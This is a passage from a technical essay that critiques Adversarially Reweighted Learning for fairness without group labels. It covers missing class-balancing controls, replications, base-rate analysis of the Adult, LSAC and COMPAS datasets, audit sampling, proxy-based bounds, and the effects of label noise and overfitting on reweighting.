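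Ranking people by their true probability gives the highest overall AUC that any model using *x* can reach, and ERM finds that ranking given enough data and capacity. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that ARL improved overall AUC because its objective is better aligned with AUC. But if ARL beat ERM by 0.9 points overall, the ERM network was not close to the best ranking, and a better-trained baseline might have narrowed the gap.

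Differences in training could have contributed to ARL's gains. With plain gradient descent, ERM could match ARL's doubled gradient by doubling its learning rate, but the tuning grid offered few chances to do so because its rates are mostly a factor of ten apart. The baselines also had extra hidden units to make up for the adversary's parameters, so the learners were not identical. Running ARL with the adversary's output fixed at a constant would show how much these differences matter.

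Finding groups could still improve AUC in a way that class balancing cannot. The best ranking for the population may not be the best within a group, because the same features may predict income differently for women and men. If the adversary's weights depend on *x* as well as *y*, they no longer change the odds by the same factor for every example, so the learner can move toward the ranking that suits one group. The remaining question is how much of ARL's gain came from this shift in ranking.

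### Changing the base rate and the share of women

To see what the adversary responds to, Lahoti and colleagues varied the share of women in the Adult training data who had high incomes. When that share was 10 percent, women with high incomes had a much higher average weight than other women. As the share rose, their weight fell and the weight of women with low incomes rose. Lahoti and colleagues conclude that ARL adjusts its weights to the base rate, and that this helps explain its higher overall AUC.

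A class-balancing method would also do this, so the experiment cannot show whether the adversary was responding to women in particular. Changing women's base rate also changes the overall rate. If women are a third of the data and 30 percent of men are positive, raising the women's rate from 10 to 50 percent raises the overall rate from 23 to 37 percent. An adversary given only the label would respond in the same direction. Lowering the men's rate at the same time, to keep the overall rate fixed, would distinguish a response to women from a response to the overall rate.

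Another experiment varied the share of women in the training data, keeping its total size fixed, and measured women's AUC on the original test set. ARL beat ERM at every share. As the share of women grew, ERM's AUC for women dropped, while ARL's was less affected. This suggests that ARL's benefit did not come from helping an underrepresented group, since its advantage should then have faded as women became the majority.

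Lahoti and colleagues attribute ERM's drop to lost information, because they had to duplicate women's records and discard men's to raise the share of women. Class imbalance might also have contributed. Since 10 percent of women and 30 percent of men have positive labels, going from 30 to 80 percent women lowers the share of positives from 24 to 14 percent. This gives a class-balancing method more imbalance to correct.

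### The missing control

Lahoti and colleagues ran no version in which the weights depend on the label alone. The simplest would be ERM with fixed weights that give positives and negatives the same total. A closer match to ARL is an adversary that receives *y* and nothing else. It can only choose one output for positives and another for negatives, so its best response is to put its half of the weight on whichever class has the higher average loss. The objective becomes

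$$\min_h\ \left[\,L(h) + \max\big(L_{+}(h),\, L_{-}(h)\big)\right]$$

where *L*₊ and *L*₋ are the average losses on positives and negatives. On Adult, the weight of each positive could rise to 1 + 1/0.23, or 5.3.

This adversary can get information about group membership only through the base rates. If it raised Black women's AUC to around 0.93 or 0.94, then ARL's gain on Adult would come almost entirely from class balancing, and a developer could get it with one line of code. If their AUC stayed near 0.88, the gain would come from the features, as the correlation assumption requires. The existing results suggest the first outcome but are not conclusive, because IPW by group and label balances the groups and the classes at once. The benefit may come from the combination, which gives rare positives in a small group an especially large weight.

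Nobody appears to have published either control for ARL. The nearest result is in *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021), which applied common class-balancing techniques to Adult with logistic regression. These techniques usually improved the model's performance but worsened its scores on measures of bias between groups. SMOTE, for example, which creates new examples of the rarer class by interpolating between existing ones, left the sensitive attributes even less balanced. The paper's remedy is to balance by class and sensitive attribute together, much as IPW by group and label does.

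Class balancing can move many more men than women above a 50 percent cut-off, and AUC within groups does not measure this gap. If ARL works like class balancing on Adult, it may widen the gap while raising AUC for every group.

### Replications and a test on chest X-rays

TomFrederik's PyTorch reimplementation extends the original experiments with images from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. It also stores the original paper's results next to the logs of the new runs for easy comparison.

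A student replication found smaller and less certain gains than the original paper. Pierre Fihey and Guerlain Messin, writing on the blog *Bloggin on Responsible AI*, first ran Lahoti and colleagues' code with its default settings. The models had overall AUCs of 0.497 on Adult, 0.518 on LSAC and 0.536 on COMPAS, hardly better than random scoring. Fihey and Messin then used a PyTorch version with settings from a grid search, which came close to the published figures on Adult and LSAC but did not reach them. On COMPAS, every AUC was below the original paper's ERM baseline.

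They tested whether ARL's improvements over their own baseline were statistically significant, and none were at *p* < 0.05. This fits the suspicion that the size of the gain depends on how well the baseline is tuned, though it does not show that ARL has no effect, particularly where the expected gain is about a point. The failure at default settings is less worrying in practice, since it would show up immediately in overall AUC, which requires no group labels.

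A larger independent test went against ARL. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture, or the absence of any finding in two large collections of X-rays, and compared performance by race and ethnicity, sex and age. Their reference method, Balanced ERM, repeats examples from smaller groups until all groups are the same size, then trains as usual. No method significantly outperformed it on the worst-off group. ARL seemed to give worse models with less well-calibrated probabilities.

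This happened even though Zhang and colleagues chose each method's settings by the worst-off group's AUC on validation data. This selection method requires group labels and should have been more favorable to ARL than the original procedure. Errors in the diagnostic labels may be part of the reason. A rule-based program extracted these labels from radiologists' reports, and an earlier evaluation gave it an F1 score of only 54 percent for "no finding" on one of the two collections. In such data, an adversary that gives more weight to high-loss examples will upweight many mislabeled ones.

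The poor calibration is less surprising. When the weights depend on the label, even a perfect learner will report distorted probabilities, as the formula for *p*′ shows. If ARL settles on weights of 4 for positive examples and 1 for negative ones, a patient with a 20 percent risk gets a prediction of 50 percent. A developer who needs probabilities and not just a ranking would have to recalibrate the model on unweighted data after training.

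Balanced ERM equalizes group sizes but does not correct the imbalance between class labels, so it is not the missing control either. It also requires group labels, which ARL does not, so a developer without them cannot use it in place of ARL. Zhang and colleagues' result still shows that ARL's large gain for the smallest group in Adult need not carry over to other data, even when someone tunes ARL using group labels.

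## Checking the assumption on a given dataset

Lahoti and colleagues tested the correlation assumption by training a linear model to predict race or sex from the other features and the label. It predicted race correctly 90 percent of the time on Adult, 94 percent on LSAC and 61 percent on COMPAS. They conclude that the groups are much easier to identify in Adult and LSAC than in COMPAS, which matches where ARL helped. But these figures mean little without the base rates, since always guessing the most common group could be just as accurate. The paper does not list the base rates, but counts for the datasets are available elsewhere.

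### Accuracy against constant guessing

| Dataset | Attribute | Accuracy of the linear model | Share of the commonest group | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Adult | Sex | 0.84 | 0.67 | +17 |
| LSAC | Race | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| LSAC | Sex | 0.58 | 0.56 | +2 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.61 | 0.51 | +10 |
| COMPAS | Sex | 0.78 | 0.80 | −2 |

Only sex in Adult and race in COMPAS show a clear signal. The two highest accuracies, for race in Adult and LSAC, are no better than a constant guess. COMPAS, where race supposedly could not be identified, is therefore the only dataset in which the model predicted race better than a constant guess.

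The Adult file records about two thirds of people as male and just under 10 percent as Black. *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) gives the White share as 86 percent, so the base rate for race is about 0.90 whether one compares Black people with White people or with everyone else. The signal for sex is strong partly because one column marks people as husbands or wives, but that column does not help identify unmarried women.

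The 27,479 LSAC records that Lahoti and colleagues used match the full bar passage study, which had 27,478 students according to *A Forked River Runs Through Law* (2014). *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) describes a version with 22,407 students, 88.2 percent White, 6 percent Black and 56 percent male. *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking* (2018) gives nearly the same shares for 21,792 students. The shares in the full file may differ slightly from these, so the 2-point difference for sex means little.

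The COMPAS base rates come from the preprocessing code that Google (2020) released for the method. The code prints one divided by each group's share of the training data, and inverting these values gives 51.2 percent Black defendants and 80.2 percent male defendants. The paper lists White and Black defendants, but the code compares Black defendants with everyone else and labels the second group "White".

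The base rate for race in COMPAS would be higher if the test had used only White and Black defendants. *Reranking individuals* (2024) uses a version with 5,278 defendants, apparently limited to those two groups. Based on the count in *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias*, about 2,100 of them would be White. That would make the base rate 0.60, so an accuracy of 0.61 would show almost no signal. However, the 7,215 records in Lahoti and colleagues' paper fit only the version with all races, so the base rate is more likely 0.51. With either base rate, the accuracies are not evidence that race is easier to identify in Adult or LSAC than in COMPAS.

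### The dispute over COMPAS

The NeurIPS reviewer who expected race to leave traces in criminal records also warned that if race could not be identified even from those records, it might not be identifiable in many other important applications. The area chair agreed and told Lahoti and colleagues that a clear explanation was critically important because researchers use COMPAS as a benchmark.

Lahoti and colleagues replied in a footnote that they had not formally studied the question, but that an accuracy of 0.61 was consistent with earlier work. They believed the demographic signals in the data were too weak to predict the groups well.

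The base rates largely settle this dispute in the reviewer's favor. COMPAS does contain some information about race, and 0.61 looked surprisingly low only in comparison with 0.90 and 0.94. Some of that information is in the label. A second set of weights printed by Google's code implies that 55 percent of Black defendants in the training data were rearrested, compared with 42 percent of the others. Guessing "Black" for everyone who was rearrested and "not Black" for everyone else would be right 57 percent of the time. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) also found a statistically significant but weak association between race and rearrest in these data.

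The footnote is right that the signal is weak, but this can't explain why ARL failed on COMPAS and succeeded elsewhere. ARL brought small gains on LSAC, where the test detected no signal for race and hardly any for sex. Signal strength fits only the result for sex on Adult, where sex was easy to predict and nearly all of the gain went to women, and class balancing could also explain that result. The failure on COMPAS must have some other cause, such as noisy labels or high losses in parts of the data where the worst-off group is not concentrated.

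### Why accuracy can miss a real signal

An accuracy equal to the base rate doesn't prove there is no signal, as the invented group D showed earlier. LSAC is a real example. According to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), 92.1 percent of the 17,491 White students in a cleaned version of the data passed the bar exam, compared with 72.3 percent of the other students. *Reranking individuals* lists 20,798 students for this version, so 3,307 are not White.

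| | White | Not White | Share not White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 16,114 | 2,391 | 13% |
| Failed | 1,377 | 916 | 40% |
| All | 17,491 | 3,307 | 16% |

The share of students who are not White is 2.5 times as high among those who failed as among all students. But most of those who failed are still White, so the most accurate guess is "White" for everyone. That guess is right for 84 percent of students, which is the share who are White.

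Balanced accuracy shows that bar results carry some information about race. It is the average of the share of group members a model identifies correctly and the share of non-members it identifies correctly. A constant guess scores 0.5 whatever the group's size, because it is right for everyone in one category and no one in the other. Guessing "not White" for everyone who failed the bar and "White" for everyone who passed is right for 27.7 percent of the students who are not White and 92.1 percent of the White students, so its balanced accuracy is 0.60. The AUC for predicting membership from the bar result is also 0.60.

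### A check with an audit sample

A developer can test the assumption properly by finding out the sensitive attribute for a small sample of people. In US lending, the exception for self-tests may allow this. *Awareness in Practice* (Rieke, Bogen and Ahmed, 2020) describes how US companies in employment, credit and health care collect or infer such data to check for discrimination, and finds that their practices are inconsistent.

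1. **Draw the sample.** Choose people at random from records that were not used in training and whose labels are known, and ask them for the attribute. Record how many refuse, because refusals by people who fear discrimination can make the sample understate the problem.
2. **Test for a signal.** Train a model to predict membership from the features and label, and measure its AUC or balanced accuracy on people it was not trained on. Use a linear model if the adversary is linear, and then a more flexible one. The model needs few inputs or strong regularization because a small sample is easy to overfit. Google's COMPAS data, for example, have hundreds of different charge descriptions.
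3. **Test for overlap.** Run the adversary on everyone in the sample, which means saving it after training instead of discarding it. Compare the group's share of the upweighted region with its share of the sample. A version without a cut-off divides the adversary's average output for group members by its average for everyone. The group gains weight if this ratio is above 1.
4. **Test for a benefit.** Compute each member's loss under ERM and under ARL, and put a confidence interval on the average change. Repeat this with several random starts for both methods. A third model trained with class weights alone would show whether the adversary adds anything to class balancing.

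Using the sample to choose ARL's settings would make the last step too optimistic, so tuning needs separate data.

These measurements can also show which of the four conditions behind the assumption has failed.

| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Neither model predicts membership better than chance, and the intervals are narrow | The data contain almost no signal about the group |
| Only the flexible model predicts membership | The adversary may be too simple to use the signal |
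| Membership is predictable, but the group gets less weight than average | The highest losses are elsewhere |
| The group gains weight, but its loss doesn't fall | The learner cannot improve on this group with these features |

Lahoti and colleagues' test covers only the linear half of step 2. It does not measure where the losses are, so even a high AUC for group membership would not have shown that ARL should help.

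### An example with 50 group members

Suppose a lender learns which group each of 500 applicants belongs to, and 50 of them belong to group B. The adversary outputs 1 for applicants in a region holding 10 percent of applicants and 0 for everyone else, so the weights are 11 and 1. The region contains 50 people from the sample, 15 of whom belong to group B.

Group B makes up 30 percent of the region and 10 percent of the sample, so it is overrepresented there by a factor of 3. Its members have an average weight of 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 1 = 4, twice the overall average, so the group has 20 percent of the total weight.

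With 15 of group B's 50 members in the region, the 95 percent confidence interval (by Wilson's formula) for the share of its members who are in the region is 19 to 44 percent. This corresponds to overrepresentation by a factor of 1.9 to 4.4. Under the earlier assumption that reweighting lowers the loss by 0.10 inside the region and raises it by 0.02 outside, a group breaks even when 17 percent of its members are inside, which is just below the low end of the interval.

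If nothing else in the data distinguishes group B, the AUC for predicting membership is 0.61, the same as for group D, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.68. A sample of this size is enough to show that the data carry some signal about membership and that the groups overlap.

The sample isn't large enough to show that ARL helps. Under the same assumptions, group B's average loss falls by 0.016, as group D's does. Suppose that losses within the group have a standard deviation of 0.4 under each model. If the lender treated the two averages as coming from different people, the interval for the change would be about ±0.16. Comparing each person's loss under the two models is more precise because it removes most of the variation between people. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, the interval runs from −0.073 to +0.041, which still includes both a large improvement and a clear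 worsening. Narrowing the interval to ±0.016 would take about 600 group members, or 6,000 applicants if the lender samples at random.

Other measures are no easier to estimate from 50 people. If the model makes errors on 10 of them, the confidence interval for the group's error rate runs from 11 to 33 percent. If 10 have positive labels and the group's AUC is 0.80, a standard formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.17. That is much larger than most of ARL's published gains, which were under two points.

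Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that audits too often compare a single number with a fixed threshold. This raises false alarms about small groups, where large gaps arise by chance, and misses real gaps in large groups. Ferrara instead uses Bayesian inference for small groups and, for large ones, a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error. Ferrara also calculates the smallest gap that an audit could detect for a group of a given size. Smaller gaps fall in a "no-power zone", where the data are insufficient to reject the hypothesis that the model is fair. With 50 group members, 450 others and error rates around 10 percent, the observed gap would have to exceed about 9 percentage points to be significant at the 5 percent level, so a smaller gap in such a sample is not evidence of fairness.

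### Proxies when there is no sample

A developer who can't ask people for a sensitive attribute may try to infer it. The best-known method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data to estimate race from surname and address. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) recount in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that the CFPB used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over auto loans to minority borrowers.

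Inferred attributes cannot replace the audit sample in step 2. If a lender guesses race from addresses and then predicts the guesses from features that include the address, the AUC will be high regardless of how well those features predict actual race.

Estimates of disparity have a more basic problem. The lender's dataset contains decisions, outcomes and proxies, the census contains proxies and race, and nothing links individuals across the two. Kallus and colleagues prove that, without unrealistically strong conditions, many different disparities are consistent with both datasets. More data of the same kind would not remove this ambiguity, so they calculate the full range of disparities that the data allow.

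The reason is visible within a single neighborhood *z*. Suppose a lender approves a share *a* of the applicants there, and group *s* makes up a share *m* of them. The share of applicants who are both approved and in the group then satisfies

$$\max(0,\ a+m-1)\ \le\ P(\text{approved},\,S=s\mid z)\ \le\ \min(a,\ m)$$

If half of the applicants are approved and half belong to the group, the lender may have approved all of the group's members or none of them.

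Take an invented city with two neighborhoods of equal size.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 80% | 40% |
| Applicants in group B | 10% | 80% |

Approved members of group B make up between 0 and 10 percent of applicants in the north and between 20 and 40 percent in the south. Group B is 45 percent of all applicants, so its approval rate is between 22 and 56 percent. Group A's approval rate is between 64 and 91 percent, so the gap between the groups could be anywhere from 8 to 69 percentage points. Weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group gives a single estimate of 28 points, which doesn't show how wide that range is.

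The lender can still conclude that group A has the higher approval rate. Stronger proxies would narrow the range. If group B made up 2 percent of applicants in the north and 98 percent in the south, the gap would have to be between 36 and 44 points. Kallus and colleagues also found that better proxies or additional assumptions narrowed the ranges in case studies of mortgage lending and dosing of the blood thinner warfarin. These ranges also need confidence intervals, because the lender estimates the approval rates and group shares from samples.

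The same bounds apply to the earlier example of a lender who uses a cut-off score of 5. Suppose an outside dataset shows only that group B makes up 10 percent of applicants at every score. Of the 200 applicants who score between 3 and 5, the model wrongly rejects 20, and 20 belong to group B. These two sets of 20 could be identical or have nobody in common, so group B's error rate is between 0 and 20 percent. The true rate is 20 percent, the top of the range, while the probability-weighted estimate is 2 percent.

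This is consistent with the earlier identity, which gives a group's loss exactly from *P*(*S* | *x*, *y*). That probability depends on the label as well as the features, and census data contain no loan outcomes. An audit sample links group, features and label for the same people, so even a small one can provide information that a very large census cannot.

### What an audit with incomplete data should report

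Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested whether hiding some or all of the group labels from the training methods changed which method an audit recommended. The audits compared ERM with four methods for reducing bias on four prediction tasks built from US census survey data.

The audit's recommendation changed in 37.3 percent of cases when labels were missing, but it changed in 53.8 percent when the audit was rerun with all the labels and a different random seed. The second figure is high partly because a new seed also selected different rows of data, so the comparison does not isolate randomness in training. Still, a changed recommendation is weak evidence about missing labels unless the audit also reports how much its results vary between reruns.

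Two of the candidate methods cannot do anything without group labels and produced exactly the same models as ERM. With no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2 percent of cases when these identical models were counted separately, and in 43.7 percent when Tomar counted them once. The lower rate is below the rate for reruns, so the 60.2 percent figure may not show that missing labels matter.

Tomar proposes nine items that an audit should disclose. Tomar did not test ARL, but each item has a natural counterpart for it.

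| Item to disclose | In an audit of ARL |
|---|---|
| All the candidate methods | ERM, class-balanced ERM and every ARL setting tried |
| The selection rule, including tie-breaks | For example, the highest overall AUC |
| Which candidates make identical predictions | ARL with a constant adversary may be nearly the same model as ERM |
| Variation between reruns | Results for each random start |
| How many group labels are known | The size of the audit sample and the number of refusals |
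| Whether missing labels depend on the group | Who refused, as far as anyone can tell |
| Gaps for combinations of attributes | Results for Black women as well as for women and for Black people |
| The worst group's accuracy, beside the population's | Whether a smaller gap came from making everyone worse off |
| Which group is worst off, and how often this changes | On Adult, the worst-off group under ERM seems to have varied between runs |

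The last item is easy to overlook because two models can have the same worst-group score even when their worst-off groups differ. Tomar looked at cases where adjusting the decision thresholds for each group had narrowed a gap by race or sex but had made results worse for combinations of the two. In 73.4 percent of these cases, the worst-off combination differed from the one under ERM. Changing only the random seed produced a different worst-off combination 58.4 percent of the time, so the threshold adjustment accounts for about 15 percentage points.

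Tomar kept every group label for evaluating the models and hid them only from the methods. The experiments therefore do not show how to audit a lender that has no labels even for evaluation. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of ARL and similar methods. A lender without labels needs either an audit sample or bounds like those of Kallus and colleagues, and should report the full range instead of a single estimate.

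New York City already requires some of these disclosures for automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, a published bias audit must give results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, along with the number of people whose category is unknown. But the city's rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, so the published results can omit the smallest groups.

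## Noisy labels, overfitting and groups that lose

ARL gives extra weight to people the model gets wrong. Some of them belong to a group the model serves badly, but for others the prediction only looks wrong because the recorded label is incorrect.

### Random errors in the labels

Lahoti and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping a fraction of the training labels in Adult and leaving the test labels unchanged. They repeated this ten times and measured the AUC for women. They compared ARL with distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains the model to improve on whichever set of examples above a chosen size it does worst on. They set that size to 20 percent of the data.

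The two methods performed about equally until the share of wrong labels passed 20 percent, and then DRO's AUC fell sharply. The threshold follows from DRO's focus on the worst-off fifth of examples. If 10 percent of all labels are wrong, at least half of that fifth must be correctly labeled, but if 25 percent are wrong, the whole fifth can be mislabeled.

ARL also gets worse as the noise increases. Its adversary receives the label as well as the features, and a wrong label often forms an unusual combination with the features. Lahoti and colleagues nevertheless think that noise makes errors hard for the adversary to identify, and they suspect that this is why ARL brought no gain on COMPAS. They would be right if the adversary received only the features, because random label flips are spread evenly across them.

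If 20 of 1,000 people whose features suggest a low income truly have a high one, flipping 10 percent of the labels leaves 18 of those 20 labeled positive and turns 98 of the 980 negatives positive. Of the 116 recorded positives, 98, or 84 percent, are then errors. A learner that fits these data well gives each of the 1,000 people an 11.6 percent probability of a positive label, for a loss of 2.15 on each recorded positive and 0.12 on everyone else. The adversary can therefore raise its objective by upweighting the recorded positives, and even a linear adversary can single them out by combining low-income features with a positive label.

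In general, if a share *p* of a region is truly positive and a share η of labels flip, the share of errors among recorded positives is

$$\frac{\eta(1-p)}{\eta(1-p)+(1-\eta)p}$$

| Truly positive in the region | 5% of labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72% | 84% | 92% |
| 10% | 32% | 50% | 69% |
| 30% | 11% | 21% | 37% |

Where a recorded label is rare, most instances of it are errors, and these are also the examples where the adversary finds high losses. With weights of 4 for recorded positives and 1 for the others, the learner's prediction for the 1,000 people rises from 12 to 34 percent. Without the flipped labels, the same weights would raise it only from 2 to 7.5 percent. Because the weights vary with the features as well as the label, these people can end up ranked above others who are more likely to have high incomes. Weights that depended on the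 label alone would preserve the ranking.

ARL's design may limit the damage because half of the weight stays uniform and a linear adversary cannot target the false positives among low earners and the false negatives among high earners at the same time. Lahoti and colleagues did not test either explanation.

*LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) supports the view that losses reveal wrong labels with a theoretical result. It studies weights computed from the probability a model gives to the recorded label and its highest probability for any label. It proves that an ideal network has a higher loss on a mislabeled example than on a correctly labeled one with the same recorded label. Among other conditions, the proof requires each true label to be recorded correctly more often than it is recorded as any other label. In the experiments, the part of the weight meant for hard examples ranked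 many mislabeled examples highly, but it also ranked hard, correctly labeled examples highly. The proof also assumes that the features determine the true label. They do not in the region above, so the 18 real high earners and the 98 errors have the same loss, and no adversary can separate them.

### What to do about random errors

Methods for noisy labels conflict with methods for disadvantaged groups. As *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) points out, the former treat low-loss examples as probably clean, while the latter concentrate on high-loss examples.

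A noise-tolerant loss function does not resolve this conflict. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that retrain a model on its own errors. A noise-tolerant model's predictions still differ from the wrong labels, as they should, so those examples still count as errors. Suppose a model is right about all 950 members of a majority and wrong about all 50 members of a minority, and 10 percent of the labels in each group then flip. Its apparent errors are now 95 mislabeled majority members and 45 correctly labeled minority members, so about two thirds of the retraining set is noise.

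Stromberg and colleagues clean the labels before retraining by replacing each one with the majority label among the example's nearest neighbors in the network's internal representation. This works when the classes form tight clusters, but it could erase the pattern that ARL needs. In the lender example, 20 members of group B repaid with scores between 3 and 5, and a vote among neighbors would relabel nearly all of them as defaulters.

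The vote also fails when the errors are concentrated in a small group, as Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. They cite earlier studies suggesting that label noise can severely degrade many methods for helping the worst-off group, especially those that rely on losses or errors, even when the groups are known. The paper's own method gives more weight to training examples that resemble a small reference set with clean labels and known groups. Mislabeled examples tend to fit that set badly and lose weight. An audit sample could serve as the reference set if someone verified its labels, though one with only 50 members of a group would provide little evidence for weighting thousands of people.

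An easier precaution is to check the records with the highest weights by hand. Training curves will not show the problem, because the held-out labels usually contain the same kind of errors. But if ARL has upweighted a region like the one above, a reviewer who checks 100 of its recorded positives should find that about 84 are mislabeled.

### Labels biased against one group

Label errors that all go in one direction for one group are more dangerous, because ARL can then make the model worse for that group while appearing to help it. Here the bias leaves a trace in the features and recorded labels, unlike in the earlier case of biased records, where it left none and the adversary had nothing to upweight.

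Suppose 100 applicants from group B share a zip code. 80 of them would repay, but the records list only 40 as having repaid. These records have little influence on a learner trained by ERM, which predicts a 75 percent repayment rate based on applicants elsewhere with similar finances. That is close to the true rate but far from the recorded 40 percent, so the adversary upweights the zip code and the learner's prediction moves toward 40 percent.

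| | Prediction | Loss on recorded labels | Loss on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reweighting | 75% | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| After reweighting | 40% | 0.67 | 0.84 |

An audit based on the recorded labels would show a large gain for group B. Training would also appear successful, because the loss in the upweighted region falls as intended. If the adversary upweighted only the recorded defaulters, the prediction would fall below 40 percent.

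Reweighting can counteract biased labels if the weights come from something other than the loss. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) describes a method that chooses weights to undo the process that biased the labels, and recounts a proof that this is equivalent to training on the unobserved unbiased labels. In a medical example from Ionescu and colleagues, clinicians screen women from some minority groups less often for postpartum depression, so the records may undercount their cases. Weights that make group and outcome independent would raise the predicted risk for these women, which may partly correct the undercount. If the records were accurate and these women had a higher true rate than others, the same weights would lower their predicted risk and cause missed cases. Determining whether the records undercount cases requires evidence from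 outside the dataset, such as a sample of women screened regardless of their records.

### When the adversary isolates single people

An adversary that can represent any function doesn't need a region at all. Its best response is an output of 1 for the person with the highest loss and 0 for everyone else, which turns ARL's objective, divided by *n*, into

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i + \max_i \ell_i$$

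With 1,000 training examples, that one person has a weight of 1,001 and everyone else has a weight of 1. Half the training signal then comes from a single record, which may be wrong.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Lahoti and colleagues' paper asked whether this was why the linear adversary did best. The reviewer also noted that the method does not guarantee contiguous regions unless the adversary learns smooth functions. The reviewer thought the paper had not sufficiently investigated this trade-off, and felt that the reply only partly addressed the concern. The published paper gives no results for deeper adversaries, so the reviewer's explanation remains plausible but untested.

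A developer can monitor this during training without group labels, and should do so even with a linear adversary. The effective number of people who share the adversary's half of the weight is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i f_i\right)^2}{\sum_i f_i^2}$$

It equals *n* if the adversary gives everyone the same output, *n*/3 if the adversary outputs 1 for a third of the people and 0 for the rest, and 1 if the adversary isolates one person. In the earlier batch of ten, with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 4. If it falls to a handful on a dataset of thousands, the adversary is picking out individuals.

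Another check is to run the trained adversary on held-out data and compare the *f*-weighted average loss with the plain average. The weighted average should be higher if the adversary has found a real region of high loss, but the two will be close if it has memorized outliers. This check does not detect random label errors, because the adversary's rule for finding them works just as well on new data with the same errors. Possible remedies for memorization include a penalty on large coefficients, a lower learning rate for the adversary, and a cap on individual weights.

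### Learners that fit every example

When the learner overfits, by contrast, the weights may stop mattering. A small model can't fit every training example, so the weights influence which ones it gets wrong, but a large network can fit them all regardless of the weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared. Networks trained with different weights gave the same label to 82 percent of test images, about the same share as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78 percent). An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, and batch normalization, which rescales the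 signals between layers, each restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it.

Those weights were fixed, while ARL's change throughout training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the theory to changing weights. Their simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained on squared loss. Each update has the form

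$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\left(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i - y_i\right)x_i$$

where η is now the learning rate and *qᵢ* is the weight of example *i*. Every update adds some multiple of each training example's features to the parameters, and the weights change only the multiples. If no example's features are a combination of the others', exactly one set of parameters that can be reached in this way fits all the labels. Any weighting that drives the training loss to zero must end there, and so must ERM.

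Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks if each weight settles at a value above zero. For linear classifiers trained on logistic loss, the weights need not settle as long as none shrinks to zero, the training loss goes to zero and the direction of the parameters converges. ARL's weights are large enough, because no example's share of the total can fall below 1/(2*n*), but they may not settle, since the learner and adversary can keep oscillating. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) also extends its analysis of how the effect of weights fades to weights that training optimizes as part of the model.

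Regularization lets the weights have a large effect only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. For wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues show that if the regularized model's training loss stays below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by on the order of √ε.

This theory probably does not apply to the original ARL experiments, because a network with 64 and 32 hidden units is almost certainly too small to fit the incomes of 28,000 people exactly. It matters more when someone applies ARL to images or text with a large network. A warning sign that it applies is a training loss near zero on almost every training example alongside a much higher held-out loss.

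Early stopping can preserve the benefit of reweighting. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ordinary training, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With class weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, ordinary training learns to separate common classes faster than rare ones by a factor of roughly the square root of the imbalance ratio, which is about 3.2 here. Reweighting removes that difference in speed but does not change the solution that training eventually reaches.

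Zhai and colleagues' weights were correct from the first step, but ARL's adversary has to learn where the losses are. If the useful period is short, it may end before the adversary has learned anything. They also caution that on benchmarks from real applications, reweighting methods did not significantly beat ERM even with early stopping.

Recent work on language models has had similar results. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, fine-tuned four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to label 1,268 sentences from messages between patients and clinicians. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard group DRO, which reweights known groups by their loss, lowered the three smaller models' F1 on the main labels by an average of 1.9 points. A version that smooths each group's loss over time, upweights only groups that stay difficult and caps their weights improved all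 four models. The groups were known categories of message content, so the experiment didn't test methods for finding hidden groups. But it suggests that large models need restrained weights, and ARL has no smoothing over time and only a loose cap.

### Errors that move from one group to another

Even with accurate labels and a learner of suitable size, reweighting can help one group by increasing errors for another. The best measurements come from simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, in which the share of a minority's cases that the model missed rose from 30.7 to 36.8 percent. Their method uses known groups, and their models received group membership as an input, so the weights and the size of the harm do not carry over directly to ARL.

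The mechanism is still instructive. In a logistic regression that includes group membership, their weights shift the log-odds of everyone in group *g* by

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) - \text{logit}\,P(Y=1\mid G=g)$$

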